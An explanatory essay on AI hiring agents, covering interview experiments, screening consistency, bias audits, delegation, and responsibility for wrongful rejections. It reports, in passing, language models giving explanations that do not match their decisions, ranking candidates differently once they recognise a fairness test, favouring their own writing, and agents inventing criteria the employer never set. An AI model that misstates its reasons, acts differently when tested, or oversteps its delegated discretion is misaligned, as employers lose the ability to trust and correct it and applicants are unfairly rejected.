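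Jabarian and Henkel suggest that the AI did well because it was consistent. In the transcripts, they found that its interviews were more structured than those of human recruiters but still responded to what each applicant said, and that this was associated with more information relevant to hiring. When many people conduct the same interview, differences between interviewers make applicants harder to compare. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised who conducted the interview, not how structured it was.

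Applicants generally did not mind the AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked it, perhaps because it was more convenient. However, applicants found the AI less natural, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, which reduces the time saved but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If an interview takes 20 minutes and the review normally takes five, a recruiter who hands the interview to an AI spends five more minutes on the review but still saves 15 minutes overall.

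This experiment strongly supports letting software conduct structured interviews for this kind of job. It provides very little evidence about letting software choose whom to hire, because recruiters made that decision in all three groups. It did not test initial screening either, since only applicants who had already passed one entered the experiment, according to the trial's registration (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*). The 12% increase is therefore not evidence for automatic rejection.

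If PSG had a fixed number of places to fill, some of the extra offers in the AI group may otherwise have gone to applicants in the other groups. Using the AI for everyone would then increase total offers by less than 12%, or not at all. This matters less if PSG was struggling to fill its vacancies.

Some applicants drop out when an AI interview is added to the hiring process. In an experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four real positions and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. About 26% (1,108) completed it. The paper suggests that applicants who finish may be more interested in the job. Finishing may also depend on having enough free time and a quiet room. If an employer considers only the applicants who finish, it loses about three-quarters of the pool without deciding to reject anyone.

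*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews in which applicants record their answers online without an interviewer, and reports that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers. Jabarian and Henkel left that assessment to people. Zhao and Wei found no evidence in the 40 works they reviewed that an AI can safely have the final say over hiring, and none of the 40 evaluates usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. A vendor who wants to sell automated final decisions should be able to produce a study that evaluates all four together.

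### Testing agents that look for candidates

Sourcing agents are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of the people they should find. TalentTrace, a benchmark built by He and colleagues, compares them on 691 requests, such as finding machine-learning engineers who are moving into biotech research. The researchers ran 21 systems on every request and had a language model judge whether each person returned was relevant. They then pooled the relevant people from all the systems and measured what share of the pool each system had found.

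TalentScout found 24.1%, and the next best system found 12.6%. Several of the researchers work for DINQ, which makes TalentScout, so this is partly a vendor's test of its own product. In a separate comparison, 25 of 30 professional headhunters also ranked TalentScout's lists first.

The scoring favours long lists. TalentScout returned about 50 people per request, of whom about 33 counted as relevant, so roughly a third of its suggestions were off-topic. The relevance test was also lenient, since it relied on a person's name, employer and job title. The paper criticises rival systems for returning people who work in the right field but fail a specific requirement, such as having changed careers. A test that only removes off-topic people could count such candidates as relevant. PeopleSearchBench, another benchmark that Zhao and Wei discuss, comes closer to what a recruiter needs because it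 checks each person against explicit criteria using live web evidence.

In a separate test of TalentScout's opening questions, He and colleagues removed half the requirements from 40 requests and had a simulated user answer the agent's questions. The agent recovered 67.5% of the hidden requirements, compared with 13.8% when it read the request only once. But the share of all requirements that it captured rose only from 29% to 41%. With half the requirements hidden, these figures imply that the version with questions captured about 15% of the requirements left in the request, compared with 44% for the version without, unless the researchers calculated the two measures differently. Asking questions clearly helps, but an agent may lose parts of the original request in the process.

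The systems' results overlapped little. About 90% of the people TalentScout returned did not appear in the results of any of the other 20 systems. Different spellings of the same name may explain some of this, and differences in the databases the systems search may explain much of it. For the biotech request, TalentScout returned 46 people and a GPT-based web agent returned five, with no one in common. Whether an employer contacts a particular engineer could therefore depend heavily on which agent it bought.

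Screening agents may select different candidates depending on how they are set up. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single judgement by a language model with an exchange between two agents, one for the candidate and one for the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some selections changed when the researchers reran the same method. The CVs were artificial, so the experiment cannot show which method chose better. An employer who switches methods and checks only the pass rate would not notice that different people are getting through.

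## What predefined criteria settle and what the agent fills in

An employer that gives a recruitment agent a list of criteria has already made some of the screening decisions, but how many depends on the criteria. The agent has little to decide when checking for "holds a forklift licence" and much more when checking for "strong communicator". If the employer asks it to "find people likely to accept", the agent has to work out for itself what to look for.

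### Rules, standards and goals

"Holds a forklift licence" is a rule, because the employer has named a fact and said what follows from it. The agent still has to work out whether a candidate has one. A CV may mention five years of driving forklifts but no licence, or a licence with no expiry date, and the employer probably never said how to handle either. Even so, two careful readers of the same documents would nearly always agree on the answer, and a rejected applicant can prove the agent wrong by producing the licence.

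"Strong communicator" is a standard, because it names a quality without saying how to recognise it. The agent must decide what counts as evidence (a well-written cover letter, say, or ten years on a help desk), how much weight to give each piece and how good is good enough. If it relies on the cover letter, it tests written English. That is the wrong test for a warehouse job, where communicating may mostly mean warning colleagues about a moving vehicle, but the employer's criterion allows it.

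The goal "find people likely to accept" specifies an outcome but no criteria for candidates, so the agent chooses the criteria as well as applying them. It might favour people who live nearby or earn less than the job pays. Zhao and Wei separate the probability that a candidate wants a job from the probability that the candidate meets its requirements, and an agent that took this goal literally would maximise the first and ignore the second. It could also adopt criteria that the employer would never have written down. For example, if parents of young children turned down long commutes more often than other people, the agent could learn to avoid anyone who seemed to be a parent.

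Employers can replace a standard such as "good communication skills" with a rule such as "two years in a customer-facing job". The rule makes the agent more predictable, but it excludes good communicators who have never dealt with customers. Zhao and Wei point out that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. A rule can have the same problem, so leaving the agent less to decide isn't always better.

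### The search for a senior retrieval engineer

Most real requests mix these types. Zhao and Wei's fictional search for a senior retrieval engineer has a requirement (experience of running search systems), a preference (multilingual work) and an open question (location). The agent may exclude people who lack the required experience, but it must still judge whether, for example, maintaining a university library's catalogue counts. It can rank people with multilingual experience higher but should not exclude those without it. It should ask the employer about location. If it guesses "must live near the office", it adds a rule the employer never set, and the recruiter may never notice because the excluded candidates do not appear in the results.

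Missing information is a separate problem, because many CVs don't say whether the candidate has the right to work in a country. The agent should leave this as "unknown" and not count it against the person. Suppose that of 100 engineers, 60 state that they have the right to work, five state that they do not and 35 don't mention it. An agent that treats a missing answer as a "no" removes 40 people instead of five. If the 35 have the right to work as often as the others, the agent has rejected about 32 eligible people to exclude three who are not.

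A single match score makes this mistake easy. If the software adds points for each criterion a CV satisfies, missing information scores zero, the same as a failed criterion. Zhao and Wei recommend judging each criterion separately, which avoids this. When an important fact is missing, the agent can ask for it, for example by requesting proof of a certificate.

An agent that may leave cases undecided needs a different measure of accuracy. Zhao and Wei use two numbers: coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk, the average loss from errors across those cases. Suppose the payroll agent could decide all 600 applications with 48 wrong rejections, or decide the clearest 400 with eight and pass the rest to a recruiter. If every error counts equally, its risk falls from 8% to 2% as its coverage falls from 100% to 67%. The employer can then judge whether the lower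 error rate justifies having a recruiter read the other 200 applications.

### The claim that the agent only applies the employer's criteria

Vendors tend to present their software as a neutral instrument. Talenteria (2026), a recruitment software company replying to criticism from Privacy International, wrote that AI can help apply the same customer-defined criteria to all candidates, whereas different recruiters may weigh the same information differently. The strong version of this claim is that the agent only applies the employer's criteria. As an argument, it runs as follows:

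1. The employer sets the criteria before the agent starts.
2. The criteria settle the result, so the same application always gets the same result.
3. Nothing outside the criteria, such as an applicant's name or writing software, affects the result.
4. The result therefore comes from the employer's criteria, and the agent adds nothing of its own.

The argument that the software only applies the employer's criteria is often sound for a simple knock-out rule. If iTutorGroup set the age limits that the EEOC alleged, the software added nothing to them. The argument gets weaker as the criteria get vaguer. This matters partly because liability may depend on whether a rejection came from the employer's criteria or the vendor's AI.

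### Who writes the criteria

Talenteria says an earlier version of its product scored applicants on broad default criteria, such as work experience, skills and education, which customers could change. It says the current version extracts more specific criteria from the job description.

The software extracts its criteria from the job description, which the employer normally supplies. Zhao and Wei note that job descriptions mix mandatory requirements with preferences and boilerplate. An employer that reuses last year's advertisement has not decided which of its sentences should rule a candidate out. It can fix this by reviewing the extracted criteria before the software scores anyone, and by keeping a copy of the version it approved.

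### Different results for the same CV

In early 2026, Privacy International tested the second premise on free trials of Talenteria and a rival platform, Manatal. It created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. For each role, a different staff member then applied to all ten listings with the same CV.

Talenteria gave the legal officer's CV scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's CV scores from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist 28% in eight of ten applications. The campaigners then told Talenteria to reject everyone who scored below 6. Two of the legal officer's identical applications scored below 6 while others passed, so under the employer's own rule the same person should have been both interviewed and rejected.

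The software did not apply the rule reliably either, even though a numerical threshold is about as explicit as a criterion can be. It left those two applications uncategorised instead of putting them in the reject folder, and also failed to categorise one that had scored 7. All the technologist's applications scored below 6, but only two went to the reject folder, while others with the same score of 2.83 did not. Privacy International suspects a technical fault.

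In one knock-out question, the campaigners asked which programming languages the applicant knew and entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The applicant listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, along with an AI coding tool. Talenteria gave this one star out of four and marked it "No match" because Java and C# were missing and the answer included languages that were not on the list. The campaigners had not specified whether an applicant needed all five languages or only some, so the software filled that in. Requiring all five is a possible reading, but it is hard to see why knowing an extra language should count against a programmer. Talenteria replied that knock-out questions are meant for strict requirements such as licences. That is sensible advice, but according to Privacy International the setup page did not include it.

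The scores from the platform's AI video interviewer also varied. The two applicants repeated scripted answers over 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Glitches may explain some of this variation, because the interviewer sometimes repeated a question or failed to ask the next one.

These were small tests of two CVs, and Talenteria says it has since changed its AI models and scoring method and now lets recruiters override a score. The tests cannot establish how often recruitment software behaves this way. But they refute the second premise as a general claim, because one CV received two different results.

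*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* tests on a larger scale whether criteria settle results. It compares a single judgement with an exchange between two agents, using 200 real job postings, each paired with three constructed CVs (strong, borderline and weak). Both methods considered required skills, experience and basic qualifications. In the single judgement, a model read the posting and the CV together, scored the match from the employer's and the candidate's perspectives, and passed the application if the average was at least 0.75. In the exchange, one agent read only the posting and the other only the CV, and a high score from one perspective could not make up for a low score from the other.

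With GPT-5.5, the two-agent method passed 42 borderline applications that the single judgement rejected, but it also rejected six strong ones that the single judgement passed, so it was not simply more lenient. The researchers then lowered the pass mark for the single judgement until both methods passed the same number of borderline applications over three runs. The single judgement passed the same 43 applications in every run and the two-agent method passed the same 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups. Of the 55 applications that passed every run under at least one method, 31 did so under only one, so their outcome depended on which method the employer used.

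Even applications that passed all three runs did not always do so again. When the researchers reran them using both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 80% of the two-agent selections and 85% of the single-judgement selections passed all three new runs.

The methods mostly agreed about the strong and weak CVs. With GPT-5.5, the single judgement passed 192 of the 200 strong CVs and the two-agent method passed 186, while neither passed any weak ones. This suggests that the criteria determine the result in easy cases, and that the agent's method decides only the close ones. GPT-5.5 wrote the CVs, and real applications may not fall into such clear groups. But a popular vacancy attracts many similar applicants, so close cases may make up much of the pool.

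### Names, hobbies and adjectives

Researchers test the third premise by changing a detail that should not matter while keeping the qualifications the same. Their results conflict on race and sex.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models about 24,000 pairs of profiles each, for real entry-level vacancies in the United States. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" for the white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

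In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When a model ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. They used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could not rule out very small effects.

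Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise obvious tests. When they showed a model four identical profiles with different names, it ranked them all equal, and 89% of the time it later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. An employer that checks its agent this way will get a reassuring result that is very weak evidence of fairness. The researchers avoided this problem by mixing the names among profiles of varying quality.

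However, names alone are a weak signal, and studies that add other cues still find differences. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and wording, with "decisive" used for a man, for example, and "empathetic" for a woman. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

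Keita and colleagues then separated the two kinds of cue, using 300 CVs and four models. When the wording was identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate in four of eight cases, while masculine wording raised it in all eight. A woman who describes herself as "empathetic" could therefore get a lower estimate even from a model that ignores her name. The study does not really contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model might invite slightly more women to interview and still estimate lower pay for them. The study also used older models, including GPT-3.5.

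Models can still favour some ethnic and gender groups when names are removed from CVs. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs in a Singapore setting. Languages gave the models clues to ethnicity, and hobbies gave them clues to gender. CVs with cues associated with Chinese and white men did better than those with cues associated with Malay and Indian women, and asking the models to explain their reasoning did not reliably reduce these differences. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cautions that being able to infer someone's background from an anonymised CV does not by itself affect a hiring decision. The Singapore study measured outcomes, but only in simulated hiring.

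Including any name on a CV can change its score. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored an underqualified CV lower with a name than without one, for men and women alike. A Claude model scored a well-qualified CV higher with a name. Neither effect favours a group, but both are unrelated to an employer's criteria.

The conflicting results probably reflect real differences between models, tasks and cues. An employer therefore can't learn from a general study whether its own agent is biased. It has to test the model and instructions it uses on the job it is filling.

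### Applications written by AI

Models may also respond to the software an applicant used to write a CV. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After controlling for measurable features of the writing, the larger models preferred their own by 67 to 82 percentage points. With a gap of 82 points, a model chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time.

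In a simulation, applicants who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the bias from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for a Llama model. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30 points.

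These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary screening. In the main comparison, the models saw only two summaries of the same career, so they had little besides style to judge. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the evaluator also sees the CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates across ten jobs, and nine models scored them out of 10. When evaluators saw only the letter, they scored the most favoured model's letters 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. By comparison, the average gap between the stronger and weaker candidates' CVs was 2.25 points.

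A small advantage can still decide close cases. In the worst pairing that Pagan and colleagues tested, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which models wrote their letters. Small models that run on an applicant's own laptop did worst, which puts people who do not pay for a better model at a disadvantage. AI wrote every letter, so the study does not show how applicants who write their own would fare.

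Privacy International's test of AI-written CVs is harder to interpret. The technologist's own CV usually scored 28% on Manatal, while a ChatGPT version scored 55% on some attempts and 78% on others. The ChatGPT version named no degree and had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in its education section. But Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that staff gave ChatGPT the whole job listing and asked it to write a CV from that, so only the ChatGPT version was tailored to the job. Talenteria, where the AI versions also did better, replied that a tailored CV contains more matching terms, and this may well explain the whole difference. That is a weak defence, though, because an employer that asks for a degree presumably does not want software to prefer a CV that leaves the degree blank.

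Text that applicants submit can influence an agent in other ways too, because a language model reads it alongside the employer's instructions.

### A gap between older and younger applicants

None of these experiments tests age, but an employer can look for an age gap in its own results. Suppose 200 of the 600 payroll applicants are over 40, and the agent holds or invites 40 of them and 140 of the 400 younger applicants. The pass rates are 20% and 35%, a ratio of 0.57, which is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. At least 56 of the older applicants would have had to pass to reach that threshold.

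Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If age and everything connected with it made no difference, a gap this large would arise in fewer than one in 5,000 vacancies of this size. But the ratio does not show that the agent used anyone's age, that the rejected applicants could do the job or that the employer broke the law. The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule do not cover age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute.

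The ratio also can't show whether the gap came from the employer's criteria or from the agent's judgement. In the table, the employer first applies a rule about payroll qualifications, then the agent judges everyone who satisfies it. Both versions produce the same final numbers.

| Step | Over 40 | Younger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any payroll qualification: satisfy the rule | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
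| Any payroll qualification: pass the agent's judgement | 40 of 100 (40%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.57 |
| Qualification from the past ten years: satisfy the rule | 80 of 200 (40%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.57 |
| Qualification from the past ten years: pass the agent's judgement | 40 of 80 (50%) | 140 of 280 (50%) | 1.00 |

If the rule accepts any qualification, the agent's judgement causes the whole gap, and the employer should find out what the agent is responding to. The employer could remove graduation dates from the 600 files and run them again. If the rule requires a recent qualification, the agent treats both groups alike and the employer's rule causes the gap. The employer must then ask whether a payroll administrator needs a recent qualification.

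An employer should check for disparities by more than one characteristic. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment agency's hiring process. Men and women did equally well overall, but the audit found disparities by age and salary level.

### Unwritten criteria in human hiring

A vendor can fairly reply that human recruiters use unwritten criteria too. "Strong communicator" is no more precise when a person reads it, and applicants' names influence recruiters as well. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring that had changed little over time. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, about the same as the gap Gao and colleagues found in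 GPT-3.5. Another review found that discrimination against older candidates was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

More human discretion does not necessarily lead to better hires. Zhao and Wei cite a study of 15 service companies that used a job test, in which managers who seemed to overrule the test more often than others hired worse people on average. The test was conventional and did not use a language model, so the study is better evidence for consistent criteria than for AI.

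An employer can also test software repeatedly on the same file, changing a name, a date or an adjective to see whether it affects the result. Privacy International could submit one CV ten times, whereas a recruiter would have recognised it by the second or third. Employers can't test a recruiter this way, and a recruiter's sincere explanation for a rejection may still leave out what influenced them.

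But this advantage only helps if the employer keeps testing. Talenteria says it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new AI model, so a result from the spring may not describe the product in the autumn. A model's quirks can also affect applicants at more employers than a recruiter's can. An applicant can avoid a recruiter who dislikes career breaks by applying elsewhere, but if a widely used model marks down career breaks, the next employer may be using it too.

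## What an employer delegates and whether responsibility goes with it

An employer that sets criteria and lets an agent decide whatever they leave open has delegated part of its hiring. Delegation means handing a task, and the authority to perform it, to a person, company or system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which responsibility and accountability move along with the task. People can take on both, but it is much less clear that software can.

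An employer can transfer four things when it delegates:

- The task is the work itself, such as reading 600 payroll applications.
- Authority is permission to act on the result, for example by sending a rejection.
- Discretion is the freedom to decide matters the employer left open, such as what counts as payroll experience.
- The duty to answer is the obligation to explain a decision, correct it if it was wrong and bear the consequences.

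An employer can delegate a task, discretion, authority and responsibility separately. A junior recruiter who drafts rejections for a manager to sign has the task and some discretion, but no authority to reject candidates. A program that emails rejections to everyone below a fixed score has that authority but no discretion. Andon Labs gave Luna, its shopkeeping agent, the task, discretion and authority, but kept at least part of the responsibility by guaranteeing the pay of the people Luna hired.

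*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) distinguishes a screener's discretion to interpret a requirement from the authority to waive it. If the payroll agent accepts ten years as a wages clerk as payroll experience, it is interpreting the requirement. If it passes a candidate with no payroll experience because the rest of the CV is impressive, it has changed the employer's rule. Many organisations let ordinary recruiters interpret requirements but allow only an administrator to make exceptions. If an employer never tells its agent where interpreting ends and waiving begins, the agent has to decide for itself.

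### A junior recruiter, an agency and an agent

A delegate's duty to answer to the employer matters only if the employer can enforce it. Four questions show how a software agent differs from the people who might do the same work.

| Can the employer... | Junior recruiter | Outside agency | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct it? | Yes, and correct it daily | Yes, within the contract | Yes, within the product's settings |
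| question it? | Yes | Yes, if the contract gives access to files and staff | Yes, but its reasons may not match its decision |
| sanction it? | Yes, with a warning or a lost bonus | Yes, by withholding fees or suing | No, though the employer may have a claim against the vendor |
| dismiss it? | Yes, under employment law | Yes, under the contract | Yes, by switching it off |

The software is best at following instructions. It can receive them at any hour and applies them to every candidate's file, but when an instruction is unclear, it may fill the gap with an assumption where a junior recruiter would ask.

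Questioning an agent is harder. Roy and colleagues tested four language models on 210 CVs and found that the reasons the models gave often did not match their decisions. People also rationalise, but a manager who questions a junior recruiter can learn how that person will handle the next case. The manager may learn very little from an agent's fluent explanation about what the agent will do next.

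Sanctions do not work on AI agents. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that bonuses and penalties work on people because people care about money, freedom and reputation. Software does not by default, and a developer who made an agent care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that sanctions are supposed to control. Kolt adds that the problem with software is often competence, while with people it is often motivation. A fine would not give a recruitment agent knowledge it lacks, such as what a wages clerk does.

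An employer can dismiss an agent by switching it off, without notice or severance pay. But an employer that has cut its recruiting staff may then have nobody left to read the 600 applications. Switching the agent off also leaves the fault in place for the vendor's other customers.

An employer can delegate a task to software, along with the authority and discretion to carry it out, but not the duty to answer for its decisions, because the software has nothing to lose if it cannot justify them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording this division in an agent's digital credentials. Ownership ties the agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act, which the owner can revoke early. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. An employer could similarly set an agent's permission to reject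 applicants to expire when the vacancy closes.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The two meanings of "agent" make this harder to see. In computing, an agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, under the principal's control and with the consent of both. Kolt takes the legal definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that requires an agent to be a "person". That includes companies, governments and anything else that can legally hold rights and obligations. Software cannot hold them, so an AI recruitment agent is not legally the employer's agent.

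A vendor can be responsible for the hiring functions that employers delegate to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court accepted in July 2024, at an early stage of the case, that such a company could count as the employers' agent.

Kolt uses the law of agency as a guide to the problems that arise when one party acts for another, without claiming that it applies directly to software. For example, the law has a sensible rule for vague instructions: a human agent must interpret them as the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes go back and ask.

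The comparison can mislead on liability. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that the same rule, applied to software, would reward companies for controlling their programs less. An employer could then reduce its liability by never checking what its agent did. The *Restatement* partly closes this loophole by also making principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training and supervising their agents. A similar rule would suit an employer that bought a screening agent without testing it and then ignored it.

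### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that responsibility can disappear altogether when a machine learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. In outline, it runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while it operates can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
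3. So neither of them is responsible for those actions.
4. Nobody else had control either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator answers for the results if the machine does what its operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer answers for them if it does something else. This division fails when machines learn. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she or he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

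Most of the dispute is about the second premise. It is false for a knock-out rule. An employer that tells its software to reject everyone over 60 controls and foresees every resulting rejection, and Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct explicit rules. The premise is more plausible for an agent built on a language model, because nobody can tell by inspecting the model how it will treat a wages clerk. It is more plausible still for LinkedIn's assistant, which also adjusts to recruiters' clicks.

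However, the reasons Matthias gives for the loss of control mostly do not apply to hiring. He says people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or acts too fast for them to intervene. But a recruiter can read the same CV as the agent, and a rejection can wait a day. His other reason is cost. An employer that sends the 420 payroll rejections unchecked has given up control to save a recruiter about a day's work, and it is hard to see why that saving should excuse the employer.

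### One wrongful rejection and three replies

Suppose the payroll agent rejects an applicant with ten years' experience as a wages clerk because it does not count this as payroll experience. Nobody at the employer or the vendor chose or expected this rejection. There are three main ways to resist the conclusion that nobody is responsible.

One reply is to hold the employer responsible for choosing to deploy the agent. It could have let the agent draft rejections without sending them, or tried it first on last year's applications. If such a trial had produced 48 wrong rejections in 600 applications, the employer would have known roughly how many to expect, though not which ones. Matthias anticipates this reply and dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but the employer would still have decided that 48 such mistakes were acceptable for the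 time saved, even if nobody chose to reject the wages clerk in particular.

It also matters who bears the loss. Matthias says that when a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars through no fault of its operator, society shares the cost. In hiring, the loss falls on a candidate who is a stranger to the employer, while the employer keeps the saving.

This reply gets weaker as the employer gets more careful. If the employer tested the agent on a thousand old applications, found no such error and had a recruiter sample the rejections, it is hard to say what the employer did wrong. It may then make more sense to hold the vendor responsible, and Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

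Another argument for holding employers responsible is that some duties cannot be delegated. A party with such a duty may pay someone else to do the work but still answers for the result, so an employer would be responsible even for a rejection it could not foresee. In hiring, the obvious candidate is the duty not to discriminate. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

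But the employer must first owe a duty. Employers may generally reject a good applicant by mistake unless the law forbids the reason, so the wages clerk may have no claim. If the title "wages clerk" were common among applicants over 50 and rare among younger ones, though, the agent's failure to recognise it could amount to age discrimination.

The remaining reply is liability without fault, which makes somebody pay for the harm whether or not they were to blame. Kolt doesn't propose a strict version of this, but he leans toward it. He would allocate liability according to who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it, since a test based on culpability encourages everyone to blame the software. The employer and the vendor are both better placed than the applicant to prevent and repair the harm.

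Under such a rule the wages clerk would get a small sum. If the 48 wrongly rejected applicants had joined the 40 people at interview, and all 88 had an equal chance, each lost a 1-in-88 chance of the job. Measured against a year's salary of £30,000, that is worth about £340. Few people would sue for that amount, but the total for all 48 is about £16,000, which an employer would notice, so the rule would need a way to combine small claims.

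None of these replies identifies a person who deserves blame for this one rejection, and if the agent was carefully tested, there may be no such person. To that extent the gap is real. But Matthias begins with two senses of responsibility: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, and being a proper target of resentment or praise. The argument mainly threatens the second. An employer that deserves no resentment can still find out why the agent rejected the wages clerk, tell the clerk and reopen the application, which is probably more useful to the clerk than knowing whom to resent.

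### When the nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a pipe that kept clogging. Headlines blamed human error. Elish does not dispute that the operators made mistakes, but she criticizes the coverage for neglecting the people who had designed the control room and run the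 plant.

A recruiter who approves rejections in batches could be in a similar position. Suppose the payroll agent presents 420 rejections with a score beside each name, and the recruiter has half an hour to review them. That leaves about four seconds per applicant, enough to click but not to open a CV. On paper, a human made every decision. Zhao and Wei call this kind of failure "decorative approval". If the rejections later turn out to be discriminatory, the employer can name the recruiter who approved them, and the person who set the half-hour limit may never be mentioned.

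A recruiter might have a full day, the complete files and a manager who welcomes objections, and still approve everything by noon. Blaming this recruiter would be fair, because they had control and neglected to use it. But the record of clicks could look much the same for a recruiter who lacked the time, the information or the freedom to object. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know how much time the recruiter had, what the screen showed and what happened to recruiters who said no. The evidence is mixed on how closely recruiters read what software gives them.

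There is also reason to doubt that recruiters will often take the blame in public. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrongful rejections also come to light slowly, usually as a pattern across many applicants. The best-known cases so far are identified with companies, iTutorGroup and Workday, not with individual recruiters. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The recruiter who clicked "approve" is more exposed to blame inside a company, where a manager has to explain a complaint to a director.

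Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people into a process just to absorb liability. They recommend making approval harder for uncertain cases, for example by requiring a written reason, while letting routine ones through. If the system asks too often, reviewers start approving out of habit. For the payroll vacancy, the recruiter might write a sentence on each of the 30 closest rejections and skim the other 390. This works only if the agent correctly identifies the close cases, and it would not have flagged the wages clerk if it had made that mistake with high confidence.

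### When agents hand work to other agents

Many recruitment products already consist of several agents. LinkedIn's product has a supervisor agent that passes work to other agents. Dhanyamraju and colleagues list a similar set in their catalogue of business agents. One agent routes recruiting requests and combines the results, and others interview candidates, schedule the interviews and keep in touch with people who might apply later.

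The law already has rules for human agents who pass work on. According to Kolt, agents can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. They then answer to the principal for what the subagent does. Tomašev and colleagues want the same for software. If A delegates to B and B to C, B would have to check C's work and could not avoid responsibility by blaming C. B should also pass on only the permissions that C needs. A scheduling agent, for instance, needs access to calendars but not the power to reject candidates.

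Software cannot answer to anybody for the work an employer delegates to it, so companies have to. When LinkedIn's supervisor agent passes a candidate to LinkedIn's evaluation agent, one company still runs both, and the employer knows whom to contact. But if the vendor's agent passes the interview to another company's agent, which runs on a third company's model, the employer may have no contract with the second or third company, and the applicant has no contract with any of the three.

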